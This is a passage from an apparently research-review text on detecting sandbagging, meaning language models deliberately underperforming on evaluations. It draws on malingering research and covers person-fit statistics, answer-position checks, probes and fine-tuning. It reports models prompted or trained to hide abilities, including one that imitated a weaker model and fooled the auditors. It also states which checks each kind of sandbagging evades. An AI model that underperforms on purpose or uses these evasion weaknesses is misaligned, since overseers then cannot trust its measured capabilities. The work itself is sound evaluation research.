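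Isler's results also suggest that feigners who know more about patients leave a weaker trace, as the argument implies. The performance curve detected 46.7% of the ordinary volunteers who were feigning, but only 16.7% of the feigning graduate students trained in neuropsychology. The students also had higher IQs, so their training may not explain the whole difference.

Item profiles do not always add much information beyond the total score. In *Assessment of feigned cognitive impairment in severe traumatic brain injury patients*, the total score on a memory test distinguished feigned from real impairment with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.95 for the easy items alone. Patients with real impairment usually did well, so a low total suggested feigning. The total score loses this advantage on a difficult test of dangerous capabilities, where many honest models also score low.

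Language models playing patients can be easier to tell from real patients by the number of symptoms they report than people feigning illness are. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared how people and models with the same total scores answered symptom questionnaires. People told to feign reported 0.6 more symptoms than genuine patients, a difference within the margin of error, while the models reported 0.7 to 2.8 more. An index designed to detect exaggeration flagged no simulated patients from 14 of the 17 models, because it counts extreme answers about rare symptoms, whereas the models reported too many different symptoms. A check that works on people may therefore miss the mistakes that models make.

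### Checks on language models

The forced-choice method has not worked well on small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models to underperform and gave them 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. No model scored below the 10% expected from guessing in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. In another condition, two of the models scored as low as 2.4% and 3.0%, so they could recognise right answers and avoid them.

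Those two models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. The third, Llama-3-8B, scored lower largely because it chose option E or F 58% of the time, regardless of which option was correct. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 points. A check of answer positions would have caught this easily. But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a more sophisticated model might not leave such a pattern.

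*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking whether a model's answers reflect the content of the questions before interpreting its score. One such check, similar to the performance curve, is whether accuracy falls as difficulty rises.

*Person fit* is a more general version of this check. It measures how probable a whole pattern of answers is for a system of a given ability. With the Rasch probabilities for a weak system, getting an easy question right and a hard one wrong is more than 50 times as likely as the reverse, although both patterns have one right answer. For a full test, the calculation starts with

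L = Σ [x · ln P + (1 − x) · ln(1 − P)]

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the expected chance of a right answer. The evaluator then subtracts the value of L expected for that ability and divides by its standard deviation. A very low result means that the pattern is unusual for any honest system with that ability.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested person fit on 196 harmful requests. They estimated each request's difficulty from many models' responses and set the threshold to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models. Clinical research has aimed for a similar limit on false alarms, according to *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025).

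In this test, refusing counted as the right answer, and sandbagging meant being more cautious than usual. Person fit flagged 90% of runs in which a model was more cautious about only one category of harm, and 97% of those in which it was more cautious only when a particular phrase appeared. When the model became more cautious on every request, person fit flagged only 35% of runs, because the answers looked like those of a model that was always that cautious.

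Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught 84% of the runs in that last group. The two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs of all kinds, but using both gives an honest model two chances of being wrongly flagged. These rates may not apply to models that hide a skill. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to evade the checks.

Even a check with a 10% false-alarm rate can flag more honest models than sandbagging ones if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are sandbagging and the check catches 90% of them. It flags 45 sandbagging models and 95 honest ones, so only about a third of the flagged models are sandbagging.

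The checks need different data for comparison:

| Check | Comparison data |
|---|---|
| Score below chance | Only the number of options per question |
| Answer positions | The same model's answers when it is trying |
| Person fit | Question difficulties estimated from many other models |
| Change in ability | An earlier estimate for the same model |
| Comparison with weaker systems | Results on each question from models that are truly weaker |

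A single weaker model is a poor standard for judging whether weakness is feigned, because two models that are both trying their best can get the same score but fail different questions. Results from several weaker models would show how much the pattern of right and wrong answers varies when no model is feigning.

Taylor and colleagues ran the hardest test of detection. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities that the team could verify. A second team had to identify those two, and could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, an honest but weaker model. The second team relied mainly on prompting the models and reading their answers, and classified only one of the five correctly.

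The team failed to detect Cedar, a sandbagging model that had learned to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, and wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be deployed. This is strong evidence that models can imitate weaker systems accurately, at least when trained in imitation. Formally comparing item profiles might have worked better than reading answers. In an easier trial game with less faithful imitations, the team caught one of two sandbagging models and wrongly accused none of the honest ones.

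In the main game, the team also suspected all three honest models. One was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The team estimated a 95% probability that this model was sandbagging, although the rules of the game encouraged extreme estimates. An automated analysis treated another honest model's accuracy of 49.9% as a sign that it was aiming for 50%.

Linear probes of the models' internal activity did better on Cedar and indicated deception across many tasks. But they also reacted to harmless habits in an honest model, such as its frequent double negatives, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such probes vary between models and generalise poorly to other kinds of deception.

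The team finally identified Cedar by training each tested model on a single correct example. Cedar's scores rose sharply after this training. In later analysis, the same method also restored the other sandbagging model's performance. But one honest model improved by 10 points on a difficult science test, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging.
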